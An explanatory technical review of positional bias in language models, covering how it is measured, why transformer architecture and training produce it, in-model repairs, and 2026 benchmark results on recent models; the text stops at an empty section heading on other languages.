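# Positional bias in language models used for medicine and code: how it causes failures and how to test for it

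## What positional bias is and how it is measured

Positional bias is a change in a language model's output caused by where information appears in the input, when the content stays the same. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives an example from MedGemma-4B, an open-weights medical model from Google. A question from a collection of Indian medical entrance examinations asks which of four arteries in Kiesselbach's plexus, the network of blood vessels at the front of the nasal septum, is not a branch of the external carotid. The model correctly answered "B" when the anterior ethmoidal artery was option B. Sadanandan and Behzadan then shuffled the same four arteries, which put the anterior ethmoidal at A and the septal branch of the superior labial artery at B. The model answered "B" again, which was now wrong.

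One pair of answers illustrates this kind of failure, but it is weak evidence about the model in general, because random guessing would pick the same letter both times in one case out of four.

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and writes its answer one token at a time. To compute each token's representation, it weighs the earlier tokens, an operation called attention. In most current models, a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the order of the tokens affects the computation from the start.

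The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. In 2023 the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had a window of about 4,000 tokens. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites models with windows above 100,000 tokens, and a reported several million for Google's Gemini.

Software often fills much of that window. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a document store, such as a hospital's guidelines, and places the passages it finds in the model's input along with the question. A ranking function or a programmer's default sets the order of those passages.

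### Order invariance

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, describe such inputs with a query $q$ and $K$ segments $s_1, \dots, s_K$. The segments can be answer options or retrieved passages, and the same notation fits source files. A permutation $\pi$ is one ordering of the segments, and a template $\phi$ joins everything into a single text:

$$x_\pi = \phi(q, s_{\pi(1)}, s_{\pi(2)}, \dots, s_{\pi(K)})$$

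If $f(x_\pi)$ is the model's answer to that text, strict order invariance requires

$$f(x_\pi) = f(x_{\pi'}) \quad \text{for every pair of permutations } \pi, \pi'.$$

The equality compares content. "B" under one order and "D" under another are the same answer if both letters stand for the same artery.

Li and colleagues set a weaker condition than strict invariance, requiring only that the average score over a whole dataset stay about the same when the order changes. A model can meet this condition even if many of its individual answers change, as long as it gains about as many correct answers as it loses. Strict invariance is also impossible to check in full when there are many items to reorder. Four options have only 24 possible orders, but twenty passages have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so tests on larger inputs can try only a small selection.

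The ideal applies only where order carries no information. Shuffling undated blood results that are listed in the order the laboratory produced them removes information, and so does shuffling the lines inside a function. Order can also matter in answer options, because some options refer to others. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, counted 78 questions with options such as "all of the above" among those they took from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Moving "all of the above" to the top of the list changes what it appears to mean.

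### Three forms of the bias

In multiple-choice questions, the bias shows up as a preference for an option's label (its letter) or its slot (its place in the list), as with the two B's above. Most tests change both at once when they move the correct answer. Li and colleagues, for instance, always print A at the top and D at the bottom, wherever they put the correct answer. If a model does better when the answer is at A, the results don't show whether the letter or the first place is responsible.

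In long inputs, a model makes less use of material in the middle than of material near either end. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), a news article on research by Xinyi Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a lawyer who uses a model to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit. The model is more likely to find the phrase if it is on the first or last pages.

A model comparing several alternatives may favor the first (primacy) or the last (recency). Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, found a related effect in free text. They asked a range of models to describe the topics on a list, and varied the order of the list. A topic's position affected the structure and coherence of the text, and some models reordered topics or left some out, though the effect varied with the model and the topic. Tasks like this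 often have no correct answer, so a tester can't measure accuracy and has to look for changes in the output itself.

### The 2023 experiment

Neglect of the middle is usually called "lost in the middle", after the paper *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023; journal version, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and whose answers annotators had marked in a Wikipedia paragraph. They gave the model each question with 10, 20 or 30 short documents, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors, passages that a search system had ranked as most relevant to the question but that did not contain the answer. They moved the document with the answer through a series of positions and kept the distractors in their ranked order. They counted an output as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere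 in it.

The table below shows accuracy (in percent) with 20 documents. The last two columns give the gap between the best and worst positions and the accuracy with no documents.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gap | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 | 35.0 |
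| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 | 48.3 |

These scores form a U when plotted against position. The paper is famous for that curve and for finding that a model can do worse when given documents that contain the answer than when given no documents. Both findings are real, but the largest effects come mostly from GPT-3.5-Turbo. It was the only one of the four models in the table to score lower with the answer in tenth place than from memory alone. The curve is shallow for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, and LongChat's barely rises again at the end. All four models are now obsolete, and large recent models show gaps of only 2 to 3 points in a similar English test by Li and colleagues.

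The U-shaped pattern persisted when Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random, and when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors. To test retrieval without ordinary language, they gave models lists of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of a given identifier. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. Putting the request both before and after the list brought every model close to a perfect score, but repeating the question in this way helped little when models had to answer from documents.

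### Length and chance

A model can do worse on long inputs than on short ones without having a positional bias. Du and colleagues took problems that models could solve in short form and inserted irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. To check that the models could still find the evidence, they separately asked them to recite the evidence and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the evidence came directly before the question. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model also kept falling as inputs grew, even while its recitation improved.

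A test has to hold input length fixed to isolate the effect of position. Figures from Liu and colleagues make it possible to separate the effects of length and position. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76.8% when the answer was in the first of 10 documents and 75.8% when it was in the first of 20, so doubling the number of documents lowered the score by one percentage point. The same doubling lowered the score by four points when the answer was in the fifth document. Moving the answer from the first to the tenth of 20 documents lowered it by 22 points.

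A test for positional bias must also rule out chance. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token, and at temperature 0 the model should always choose the most probable one. Commercial model services can still return different outputs at that setting, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Those figures include any change of wording, so they overstate how often the answer itself changed. But accuracy can also vary by a few points between runs at the same settings, most of all for models that reason at length before answering, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation.

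The control is to repeat one order several times and measure how much the score varies. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Medmarks*, using M-ARC, a small medical benchmark. Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 points apart when they shuffled the answer options between runs and 2 points apart when they kept the order fixed, so most of the variation came from the order. For GPT-5.1 the gaps were 5 and 3 points, a difference that could easily be noise with so few questions.

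### Three measures

Position spread is accuracy at the best position minus accuracy at the worst:

$$\Delta = \max_k \text{acc}(k) - \min_k \text{acc}(k)$$

Here $\text{acc}(k)$ is the accuracy over all questions when the correct option, or the passage with the answer, is at position $k$. The gap column in the table above lists position spreads.

Flip rate is the share of questions for which a model picks different content when only the order of the options changes. Hanna and Feng count a question as flipped unless the model picks the same content under every rotation of the options (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC). Measuring flip rate doesn't require an answer key. The result depends on how many orders the tester tries, because each additional order is another chance to catch a change, so flip rates from different studies are often not comparable.

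A stricter measure is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every order tested. This share cannot exceed the model's accuracy under the worst single order.

A model that always answered "B" would score about 25% on a four-option test with evenly placed answers, the same as random guessing. Its position spread would be 100 points, its flip rate would be 100%, and the share of questions it got right in all four rotations would be zero. A model that always chose the same wrong answer to a question, wherever that answer appeared, would have a flip rate of zero, so a flip rate means little without the model's accuracy.

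Average accuracy can hide a lot of positional bias. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions under two orders and gets 80 right each time. Let $x$ be the number it gets right only under order 1. Because the totals are equal, it also gets $x$ right only under order 2. It therefore gets $80 - x$ right under both orders and $20 - x$ wrong under both. The last number cannot be negative, so $x$ is at most 20, and the number of questions that switch between right and wrong, $2x$, can be anywhere from 0 to 40.

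| Right under both | Right only under order 1 | Right only under order 2 | Wrong under both | Changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

The difference between the two accuracies is zero in every row. With four orders that each score 80, the number of questions answered correctly in every order can vary even more. If the model misses a different 20 questions in each order, it gets only 20 of the 100 right every time.

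A model can be about equally accurate wherever the correct option appears and still change many of its answers when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng gave 1,140 MMLU questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 84.5%. Its accuracy hardly depended on the correct option's position (the standard deviation across the four positions was 0.42 percentage points). Yet its answers to 22.5% of the questions, about 257, changed when the options were rotated, so it can have answered at most 77.5% correctly under all four rotations. Hanna and Feng used a hosted service, and some of those changes may be due to chance. One measure can also improve without the other. When Hanna and Feng told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, the standard deviation across positions fell from 5.56 points to 0.81, but the share of questions with changed answers stayed at a little over half.

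The same arithmetic applies to the 2023 experiment, for which Liu and colleagues reported accuracy by position. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points between first and tenth place. At least 22% of its answers must therefore have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the share could be as high as about 70% with the same averages.

### Why users do not notice

Warner and colleagues note that clinicians already use language models in routine work, through both public chatbots and tools inside electronic health record systems. Programmers use them through editors that gather files into the prompt. In both settings, someone chooses the order of the input or lets software choose it, usually without knowing that the order matters. As Wu put it in the MIT article, "You just feed it your documents in whatever order you want." The article lists medical systems and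 code assistants among the tools that could benefit from a remedy for positional bias.

When the order of the input causes a wrong answer, no error message appears. The answer is as fluent as any other, and the user has seen only one order, so has nothing to compare it with. A doctor who knows the right answer may catch the mistake, but doctors are least likely to know it in the cases where they need to ask. In code, a compiler rejects a malformed program but accepts a well-formed patch that ignores a permission check in the eleventh of twenty files.

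## Why transformers weigh some positions more than others

Almost all current language models are transformers. Liu and colleagues note that a transformer's attention can in principle retrieve any token equally well, so their U-shaped curve, which shows models neglecting the middle of an input, is surprising. They compare it to the serial-position effect in psychology, in which people tend to remember the first and last items of a list best. Later work traces part of the unevenness in transformers to the way attention accumulates over many layers, but it is less clear how far this accounts for wrong answers.

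### How stacked layers favor early tokens

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In simplified terms, each layer replaces every token's representation with a weighted average of the representations that the token may attend to. The layer gives each permitted token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final representation, so each input token's influence on the prediction depends on how much it contributes to that representation.

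An example with four tokens shows the effect. Suppose that every token gives equal weight to itself and to each token before it. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses this pattern to describe an untrained network, whose random scores favor no token in particular. In the matrix below, each row holds one token's weights:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

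After one layer, the last token's representation contains a quarter of each input token, so there is no bias yet. In the second layer the last token again averages four representations, but these are now mixtures. Token 1 could attend only to itself, so its representation is still pure token 1. Token 1 also makes up half of token 2's representation, a third of token 3's and a quarter of token 4's. Its share after two layers is

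$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.52.$$

Token 4 appears only in its own representation, so its share is a quarter of a quarter, or about 0.06. Tokens 2 and 3 have shares of 0.27 and 0.15. The first token gets over half the weight, even though neither layer gave it extra weight, because more routes lead from it to the last token.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this drift continues as layers are added, even when the weights are unequal. Let $A^{(t)}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $t$, counting from zero, and let $P^{(t)} = A^{(t)} \cdots A^{(0)}$. The entry $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is then the share of token $i$'s representation that goes back to input token $j$. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, under a causal mask,

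$$\lim_{t \to \infty} P^{(t)}_{i1} = 1 \quad \text{for every token } i,$$

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1 - (j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t \quad \text{for } 1 < j \le i,$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is less than 1 divided by the number of tokens. In words, the first token's share approaches 100%, and every other token's share shrinks at least exponentially with depth.

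The theorem assumes that the size of the query and key matrices, which produce the attention scores, stays below a fixed bound in every layer. It also assumes that the running product of the value matrices, which transform what each token passes on, stays bounded. The model in the theorem consists of attention alone, with one set of weights per layer and no position encoding.

The assumptions keep the scores within a limited range, so softmax gives every permitted token a weight of at least $\varepsilon$. In each layer, some of the weight on token $j$ and later tokens therefore moves to the $j-1$ earlier tokens, and the causal mask prevents it from moving back. Wu and colleagues proved a similar result for models in which each token can attend only to a limited window of preceding tokens. Narrower windows slow the drift toward the first token but don't stop it.

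Real models do not collapse onto their first token. If they did, they could not answer a question at the end of a prompt. The theorem leaves out the residual connection, which every large transformer has.

### What residual connections restore

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so each token carries its earlier representation forward along with whatever attention brings in. If the two parts have equal weight, the matrix for one layer becomes $N = 0.5I + 0.5M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged. Two layers give

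$$N^2 = 0.25I + 0.5M + 0.25M^2.$$

The first term is the quarter of the weight that skips attention in both layers. For the last token, all of that quarter stays on token 4, and token 4's shares of the other two terms bring its total to 0.39. Tokens 1 to 3 get 0.26, 0.19 and 0.16, so the weights form a lopsided U.

The U depends on how much weight attention has relative to the residual connection, and on the number of layers. The same calculation for deeper stacks gives the last two rows of this table:

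| Attention's weight per layer | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual) | 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

A half-weight residual only delays the collapse. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) generalized this observation by letting attention's weight $\lambda_t$ differ from layer to layer. Under boundedness assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, they proved that the outcome in an infinitely deep network depends on the sum of $\lambda_t$ over all layers. All the weight ends up on the first token if the sum is infinite, but later tokens keep some if it is finite. Any constant $\lambda_t$ above zero has an infinite sum and so leads to collapse.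 Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem describes a tendency in them but cannot determine where the weight ends up.

A more informative test used ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in each input token affected the probability of the predicted next token. They averaged the results over 256-token texts from three collections and compared these influence profiles with the theory's predictions. They measured error as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed half-weight residual, and 0.09 with weights measured separately in each layer.

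They also multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six of the models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether influence would shift toward or away from each end of the text, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. This is better evidence than the fit alone because the predictions used only measurements taken before the change.

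However, the layer weights came from trained models, and the attention patterns did too for models with rotary position encoding (explained below). Chowdhury objects that this makes the argument for an architectural cause partly circular, and studies networks before training instead. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with a 2,048-token input, influence across positions already formed a U that closely matched a formula derived from repeated multiplication by $N$ (rank correlation 0.99). Untrained GPT-2 models also showed a U.

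Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that the formula gives a steady decline from the first token and then a spike at the last one, whereas trained models show a broader rise toward the end. Chowdhury's own measurements support them on this point, since the rise in the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B covered roughly the last 10 to 15% of the input. Architecture alone seems to produce a rough U-shaped curve, which training then changes.

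### Attention sinks

Trained models often give a large share of attention to the first token even when it means nothing, for example when it only marks the start of the text. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Softmax weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant, and a common explanation is that models learn to put the unneeded weight on the sink.

Wu and colleagues connect sinks to their theorem. Under a causal mask, the first token is the only one that every other token can reach, directly or through intermediate tokens. If a mask makes the first several tokens available to all the others, the theory predicts that these tokens will share the weight. Earlier experiments cited by Wu and colleagues found sinks on all of them. Replacing softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero weakened the sinks, which is also consistent with the theory.

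However, the theorem and sinks are less closely related than they seem, because a sink is a high weight within a single layer and the theorem concerns the combined effect of many layers. In the four-token example, the first token dominates even though no layer contains a sink. The theorem shows why the first token is a convenient place for a sink, but a model still has to learn to put one there.

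### What position encodings add

The causal mask provides some information about order, but most models also encode position explicitly. The most common method, rotary position encoding (RoPE), rotates each token's query and key vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score for a pair of tokens depends on the distance between them. Wu and colleagues showed that within one layer this can make attention decrease gradually with distance. ALiBi, an alternative, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score, which causes a much steeper decline.

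Both methods favor recent tokens within a layer, and stacking layers works against them. For ALiBi with penalty $m$ per token, Wu and colleagues found that the combined weight on a token $x$ places back is roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x} e^{-mx}.$$

The first factor is the number of routes between the two tokens, which grows with distance, and the second is the penalty. Their product peaks at about $x = t/(e^m - 1)$. For $t = 24$, the peak is about 20 tokens back with $m = 0.8$, the value in their experiments, and about 228 tokens back with $m = 0.1$. Doubling the number of layers doubles both distances.

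RoPE may contribute to the bias of a trained model even though it isn't needed for the initial U. Developers have put much effort into modifying RoPE so that models use long inputs better. Chowdhury argues that this treats a symptom, because removing RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 model left the U almost unchanged. But an untrained model is the only case where RoPE should have no effect, since rotating random vectors produces more random vectors. The result from Wu and colleagues assumes that queries and keys already point in similar directions, which training can bring about.

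### Architecture or training

Other experiments suggest that the U is learned. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the item in a list of eight that matched a query, and controlled where the match appeared during training. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favored the start of the list. Accuracy formed a U only when the match was always first or last in the training data, and only in networks with a position encoding. Networks with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favor the first place but not the last.

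Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion. In their experiments, training on tasks that require long-term retrieval led to primacy, and training on tasks weighted toward recent material led to recency. Training on both produced the U-shaped curve. They see the curve as an adaptation to mixed demands rather than a loss of information. Some psychologists propose a similar adaptation in human memory. Architecture also plays a role, since they found that attention sinks and left-to-right processing encourage primacy.

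The layout of the input also affects attention. In *Attention Basin* (2025), Yi, Zeng and colleagues gave ten models a series of documents and measured how much attention each document received from the question's tokens. The first and last documents received the most. This U-shaped pattern disappeared when they removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together. A bias that depended only on a token's place in the sequence should have remained. The influence profile of Chowdhury's pretrained model also had spikes wherever one excerpt ended and another began, which the untrained version lacked.

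Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found that scrambling the words of a text hardly changed how four models distributed importance over positions (correlation above 0.99). The bias is therefore unlikely to come from the content of a particular text. But it could still come from either architecture or training, because a bias learned in training would also appear on scrambled text.

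Rahimi and colleagues also report that recency grows with depth while primacy fades. This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues because the two papers measure different things. Rahimi and colleagues measure which token's representation matters at a given layer. By the final layer, only the last token's representation can matter, because the model makes its prediction from it. Wu and colleagues trace that representation back to the input tokens it came from, and information from the first token can reach the last token in early layers and stay there.

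Much of the disagreement comes from such differences in what researchers measure. Experiments on untrained networks show that architecture is enough to make influence uneven, which is compatible with the finding from small trained networks that training data can determine whether accuracy follows a U-shaped curve across positions.

### Influence is not accuracy

The theories of Wu and colleagues, Chowdhury, and Herasimchyk and colleagues all describe how much each input token can influence the output, but none predicts how often a model will answer correctly. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work, and Chowdhury states that influence does not directly measure retrieval.

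Influence can vary much more across positions than accuracy does. In Chowdhury's pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, the most influential position had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential one. A model whose accuracy followed that curve would miss almost everything in the middle of its input. MPT-30B is a better comparison because researchers have measured both influence and accuracy for it. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that influence peaked at both ends of a 2,048-token input in all ten of their models, including MPT-30B. Yet the accuracy of the instruction-tuned version varied by only 4.5 points across positions in the 2023 experiment.

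Training can override the default because learned attention depends on content. If a token in the middle is relevant to the last token, a single layer can give it a high weight and copy its information directly to the end. The four-token example excludes this by making all the weights equal.

Models with nearly the same design can also differ widely in positional bias. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2023 document test without the document numbers. With 20 documents, the position spread was 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.5 for Qwen1.5-7B. Both models have a causal mask, residual connections and RoPE, so these components alone cannot explain the difference. A model's architecture is a reason to test it for positional bias, but it gives little indication of how large the bias will be.

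### Repairs inside the model

Some researchers have tried to remove the bias by changing the model's computation without retraining it. These changes require access to the model's internals, so customers who use a model only through a hosted service can't make them.

Attention calibration, from Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, starts from the idea that the attention a document receives is the sum of two parts:

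$$\text{attention}(d, k) \approx \text{relevance}(d) + \text{bias}(k),$$

where $d$ is the document and $k$ its position. To estimate the bias, they put the same meaningless document at each position and record the attention it gets. Subtracting that amount from a real document's attention leaves an estimate of its relevance. They then rescale the model's attention so that each document's share reflects this estimate.

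The subtraction works well for finding the right document. When the answer was in the middle of 20 documents, Vicuna-7B's raw attention ranked the right document in the top three 21% of the time, compared with 68% for the calibrated attention. The raw attention evidently did reflect the document's relevance, but the effect of position obscured it. Rescaling the attention raised answer accuracy by 6 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle.

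Hsieh and colleagues tested only two models, both now old and with 7 billion parameters, on two question-answering datasets. The method also needs additional runs of the model for each position, so the computation required grows with the number of documents. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that it also removes a preference that may be useful when important material tends to come first or last.

A more radical approach makes the order of the documents irrelevant by design. This requires changing both the causal mask and the position numbers, since either can reveal the order. An early version, Set-Based Prompting, processes the documents separately and gives them all the same position numbers. A later one, PINE, lets documents attend to one another and arranges them by similarity, which it recalculates throughout the model. RoToR sorts the documents once by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical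 order, and treats the sorted list as a circle. To process a document, it numbers positions around the circle so that this document comes last and can attend to all the others. The question always comes after the same sorted list.

The table shows the percent accuracy of these schemes in the test by Yoon and colleagues, with the answer at each of five positions among 20 documents.

| Model | Scheme | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
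|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 54.8 | 52.6 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 51.0 |
| | Set-Based Prompting | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| | PINE | 56.2 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| | RoToR | 61.4 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Original | 72.5 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| | PINE | 59.1 | 59.4 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| | RoToR | 62.6 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 62.7 |

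Set-Based Prompting's accuracy doesn't change with the answer's position, but it gets only about half as many answers right as the unmodified Llama. RoToR improves Llama at every position, so it must do more than even out accuracy across positions. With Qwen1.5-7B, RoToR raises accuracy by about 4 to 7 points when the answer is in the middle but lowers it by 10 points when the answer comes first. A search system that usually ranks the right document first would therefore do better with the unmodified Qwen model.

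RoToR also still depends on the order its sorting rule produces. Reversing the alphabetical sort lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Sorting the documents alphabetically before sending them to an ordinary model would make answers equally consistent, but it would not reduce the model's positional bias.

RoToR lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions from 68.3% to 63.2% with the options in their original order. Because some MMLU options depend on order, Yoon and colleagues also ran both versions of the model and took the more confident answer, with a bonus for the original model. This raised accuracy to 68.5% but brought back most of the sensitivity to order. Reversing the options lowered the combined score by 3.4 points, compared with 3.5 for the unmodified model.

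## How much positional bias remains in recent models

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and others ranging from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They placed the correct answer to MMLU multiple-choice questions at A, B, C and D in turn, and varied the position of a needed document among 20. They conclude that positional bias is pronounced in small models and in languages other than English, shrinks with model size and step-by-step prompting, and nearly disappears in models that reason at length. Their results support the conclusions about small models and step-by-step prompting better than those about other languages and lengthy reasoning.

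### Answer options in English

The first test used about 14,000 MMLU questions, each asked at temperature 0 with the correct option in each of the four positions. Li and colleagues tried four prompts: one asked for the letter directly, one put five solved examples before the question, one added "Let's think step by step" (chain-of-thought prompting), and one gave five examples with worked reasoning. The table shows the position spread in percentage points.

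| Model | Direct | Five examples | Step by step | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

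Qwen3-1.7B had the largest spread, with accuracy falling 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. This result depends on the prompt as much as the model, because the spread was 15.3 points without examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues note that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed, which could bias a model toward some letters. The same examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's spread from 1.6 to 10.1 points but lowered Qwen3-32B's.

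Increasing model size reduces positional bias mostly among the smaller models. Averaged over the four prompts, the spread drops from 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 5.4 for Qwen3-8B. Above that size there is no clear trend, with 3.8 for Qwen3-32B, 6.6 for Qwen3-235B and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4. When asked for a letter directly, DeepSeek-V4 had a larger spread than Qwen3-8B. Total size is also a crude guide to how large the spread will be. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and both had larger average spreads than Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters.

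Step-by-step prompting has a more consistent effect. It reduced the spread in six of the eight models, most of all in Qwen3-1.7B (from 15.3 points to 5.1). GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1.6 to 3.4. Individual answers can still change even when the spread shrinks, as Hanna and Feng found with Llama-3.1-8B.

GPT-5.2 is the exception when the prompt includes worked examples. Its spread of 8.1 points is the largest in that column and nearly four times its spread with five plain examples. Li and colleagues describe positional bias under this prompt as consistently low, which doesn't fit their result for GPT-5.2. Developers therefore can't assume that adding worked examples to a prompt will reduce the bias.

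The claim that thinking models are "nearly immune" to positional bias rests on results from DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. A thinking model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and both of these models can run with thinking on or off. In the answer-option tests, V3.2's accuracy varied less across positions with thinking on. V4 already showed little bias with the step-by-step prompt, and its accuracy was lower with thinking on, perhaps because it overthought simple questions. In the document tests, both models' results varied less across positions with thinking on.

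To see why thinking helped with documents, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions that V3.2 answered correctly at more of the five positions with thinking than without. In 25, the version without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 18 it had missed the most relevant document. They could not explain the other 22. These are gains in total accuracy, so they don't show that the document's position mattered less.

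### One document among 20

The document test used reading questions from MLQA, a multilingual dataset. Li and colleagues put the document with the answer in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th place and filled the other 19 places with random documents from the same dataset. They used 500 questions per language and ran the models without thinking mode. The table shows position spreads.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
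|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Most models still did better with the document near either end, but these spreads are far below the 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. Part of the difference may come from using random documents as distractors, which are easier to rule out than the search results used in most of the 2023 tests.

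Spreads of 2 or 3 points may also be chance. Even a model that favors no position will usually have a spread above zero. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers (50 of 500) change between right and wrong from one position to another, and that gains and losses are equally likely. The difference between two positions then has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{50}}{500} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

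This corresponds to random variation of about $1.4/\sqrt{2} = 1.0$ point in each position's score. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of five such scores is about 2.3 times that, or 2.3 points. Six of the eight models had English spreads of 2.1 to 2.8 points, as expected for a model with no preference. If 20% of the answers changed, the expected spread would be 3.3 points.

Under the same assumption, the expected spread for four positions and 14,000 questions is only 0.4 points, so chance can't explain differences of several points in the English MMLU results.

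### Other languages

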